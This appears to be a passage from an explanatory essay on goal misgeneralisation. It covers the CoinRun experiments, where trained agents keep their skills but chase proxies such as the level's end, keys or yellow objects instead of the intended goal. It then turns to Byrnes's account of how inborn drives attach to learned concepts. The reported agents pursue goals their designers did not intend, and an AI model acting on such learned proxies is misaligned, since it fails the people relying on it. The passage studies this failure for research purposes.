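Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced a similar failure in trained agents. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns it 10. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them.

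In training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue a different goal from the one it was trained for. They distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent gets stuck or behaves at random.

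The researchers test whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following an arbitrary set of responses by comparing how probable its path would be in each case. In a small grid world, an agent that walked to the goal's old position had a negative log probability of 14.1 if it was pursuing a goal and 30 if it was following arbitrary responses. Lower values mean the path is more probable, so this agent looked purposeful. For an agent that got stuck when its starting position changed, the figures were 72 and 69. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as environments grow, and the researchers didn't use it for CoinRun.

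An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its score needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper on the same game, reports that a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, while an agent to which the coin was effectively invisible got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the standard agent may have done slightly better because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Someone who looked only at the standard agent's success rate would think it was trying to get the coin in most levels.

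Changing the training levels helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to get it wherever it was. Both methods work because the designers already knew that position was the problem. *CoinRun* instead describes an agent called ACE that kept learning in the changed levels without reward information, and reports that it generalised to the intended goal.

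### Whether the concept or the goal is at fault

The reward in CoinRun came from the game's record of where the coin was, so the designers had specified it exactly. The fault was in what the agent learned. It may never have formed a concept of the coin, or it may have distinguished the coin from the scenery but not learned to pursue it.

Langosco and colleagues looked inside the agent, which has an *actor* that chooses moves and a *critic* that estimates how much reward is still to come. Across 950 images, the critic's estimate was much higher near the end of a level but did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was visible. This shows that the critic did not assign value to the coin, but the network might still have represented it. A probe like the one used on the Othello network could test that.

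The critic valued the wall at the end, so the researchers made the wall permeable. The actor moved straight through it all 114 times the agent reached it. The training goal had therefore become different things in two parts of the same agent: the actor was heading right, while the critic gave its highest value to standing at the wall.

In another of their games, the fault is more clearly in the goal. The agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening chests earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, and in test levels the ratio was reversed. In the test levels, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It could tell keys from chests well enough to use both, but it had learned to pursue keys, which had almost always been worth having in training. It also made a mistake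 about what a key is. The game shows the collected keys in a corner of the screen, and the agent occasionally spent the rest of a level trying to collect those.

A maze experiment is closer to a pure case of the concept problem. An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The agent was still pursuing its target, but that target turned out to be yellow things rather than lines. Both targets fit the training, so the choice was an error only if the designers had meant lines.

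In the driving example, the designers wrote the rule, and only the concepts came from training. When the ambulance drove at a pedestrian, they could therefore trace the fault to `red_light`. The CoinRun agent learned its concepts and its goal together from the same reward. Labelling coins would help if the agent lacks the concept of a coin, but labels alone may change nothing if it has the concept and doesn't pursue the coin.

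### How inborn drives attach to learned concepts

People also have goals that depend on concepts they didn't start with. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute asks how this is possible. On his view, people are born with a drive to feel liked and admired, which depends on circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Suppose your acquaintance Rita implies that you are stupid. Your ideas of Rita and of insults are patterns of activity in a part of the brain that learned them from scratch. The inborn circuits somehow have to respond to these patterns, even though the genome can't specify in advance which neurons will come to represent Rita.

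Learning alone doesn't explain how the brain makes the connection. A learning process needs a signal that indicates when it is right, and that signal must come from something that already responds to insults or praise.

In his first sketch of an answer, Byrnes suggests that goslings like the ones that followed Lorenz have a crude inborn detector that responds to anything roughly like a mother. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, its signal trains a second circuit to recognise the particular object in view. The second circuit then stops learning and guides the gosling from then on. The crude detector also accepts boots and boxes, so a gosling without a mother may become attached to one of those.

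The May 2026 version of his longer proposal, *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), applies the idea to people. It has four parts:

- Crude detectors in the brainstem respond to simple patterns, such as the movement of a spider or the sight of a face. They make mistakes in both directions. A detector for venomous spiders may respond to a centipede and miss a spider that sits still.
- Predictors elsewhere in the brain learn which of a person's concepts tend to accompany each detector's response. Someone can then feel nervous on being told that there is a spider behind them, even though they haven't seen it.
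- When a detector responds, it also pulls the person's attention to the cause. Otherwise a woman who was daydreaming about a pop star when a spider appeared might learn to be nervous about the pop star.
- When the brain detects another person, it briefly pays less attention to the body's own sensations. Any feeling it represents at that moment is then likely to be what the other person feels, and inborn circuits can respond to it with compassion or spite.

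This hypothesis has uneven support. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes considers the first two parts rock-solid, feels good about the other two, and regards his accounts of particular social drives as much more speculative.

The inborn detectors, much like foundation models, can supply labels that take little effort to produce, but the predictors may pick up the detectors' systematic errors, such as the fear of centipedes. The arrangement might still work when concepts change, because the detectors stay the same while a person's ideas develop. If her concept of a spider splits into several species, each new encounter can train the predictors again. A circuit that stops learning, like the gosling's, lacks this protection. If the gosling's other visual circuits kept changing, the frozen one might receive signals it had never learned to interpret.

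### What the human case supports

De Blanc suggests studying how people reinterpret their values when their view of the world changes, and people do seem to manage this. When physicists stopped thinking of heat as a fluid and started explaining it as the motion of particles, people did not have to reconsider whether to light a fire in winter. Most people also grow up wanting to be liked by others, without anyone defining "liked" for them. So drives can clearly attach to roughly the right learned concepts, and they commonly do.

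But grounding in people still depends on some specification. If Byrnes is right, the genome specifies the detectors and when their signals should train the predictors. The human case supports the idea that a crude, partial specification can be enough when learning fills in the rest. Designers would still have to find one that works for concepts such as `red_light`, which have no inborn detector to copy.

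The result also isn't reliable in the sense that an engineer needs. Byrnes notes that the drive to feel liked varies a lot from person to person and seems to be absent in some psychopaths. He takes this as evidence that the drive is inborn, but it also means that the same general mechanism doesn't produce the same goals in everyone. Langosco and colleagues point to a nearly universal failure. Natural selection favoured whatever led people to leave more descendants, yet people tend to care more about food and love than about their number of descendants. Those proxies worked well in the conditions in which they evolved, much as running to the right worked while the coin was at the end of the level.

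Unlike natural selection, designers can copy an agent that turned out well, so they don't need a method that works every time. But if the copies kept learning in different places, the same rule could become ambiguous in a different way for each of them.
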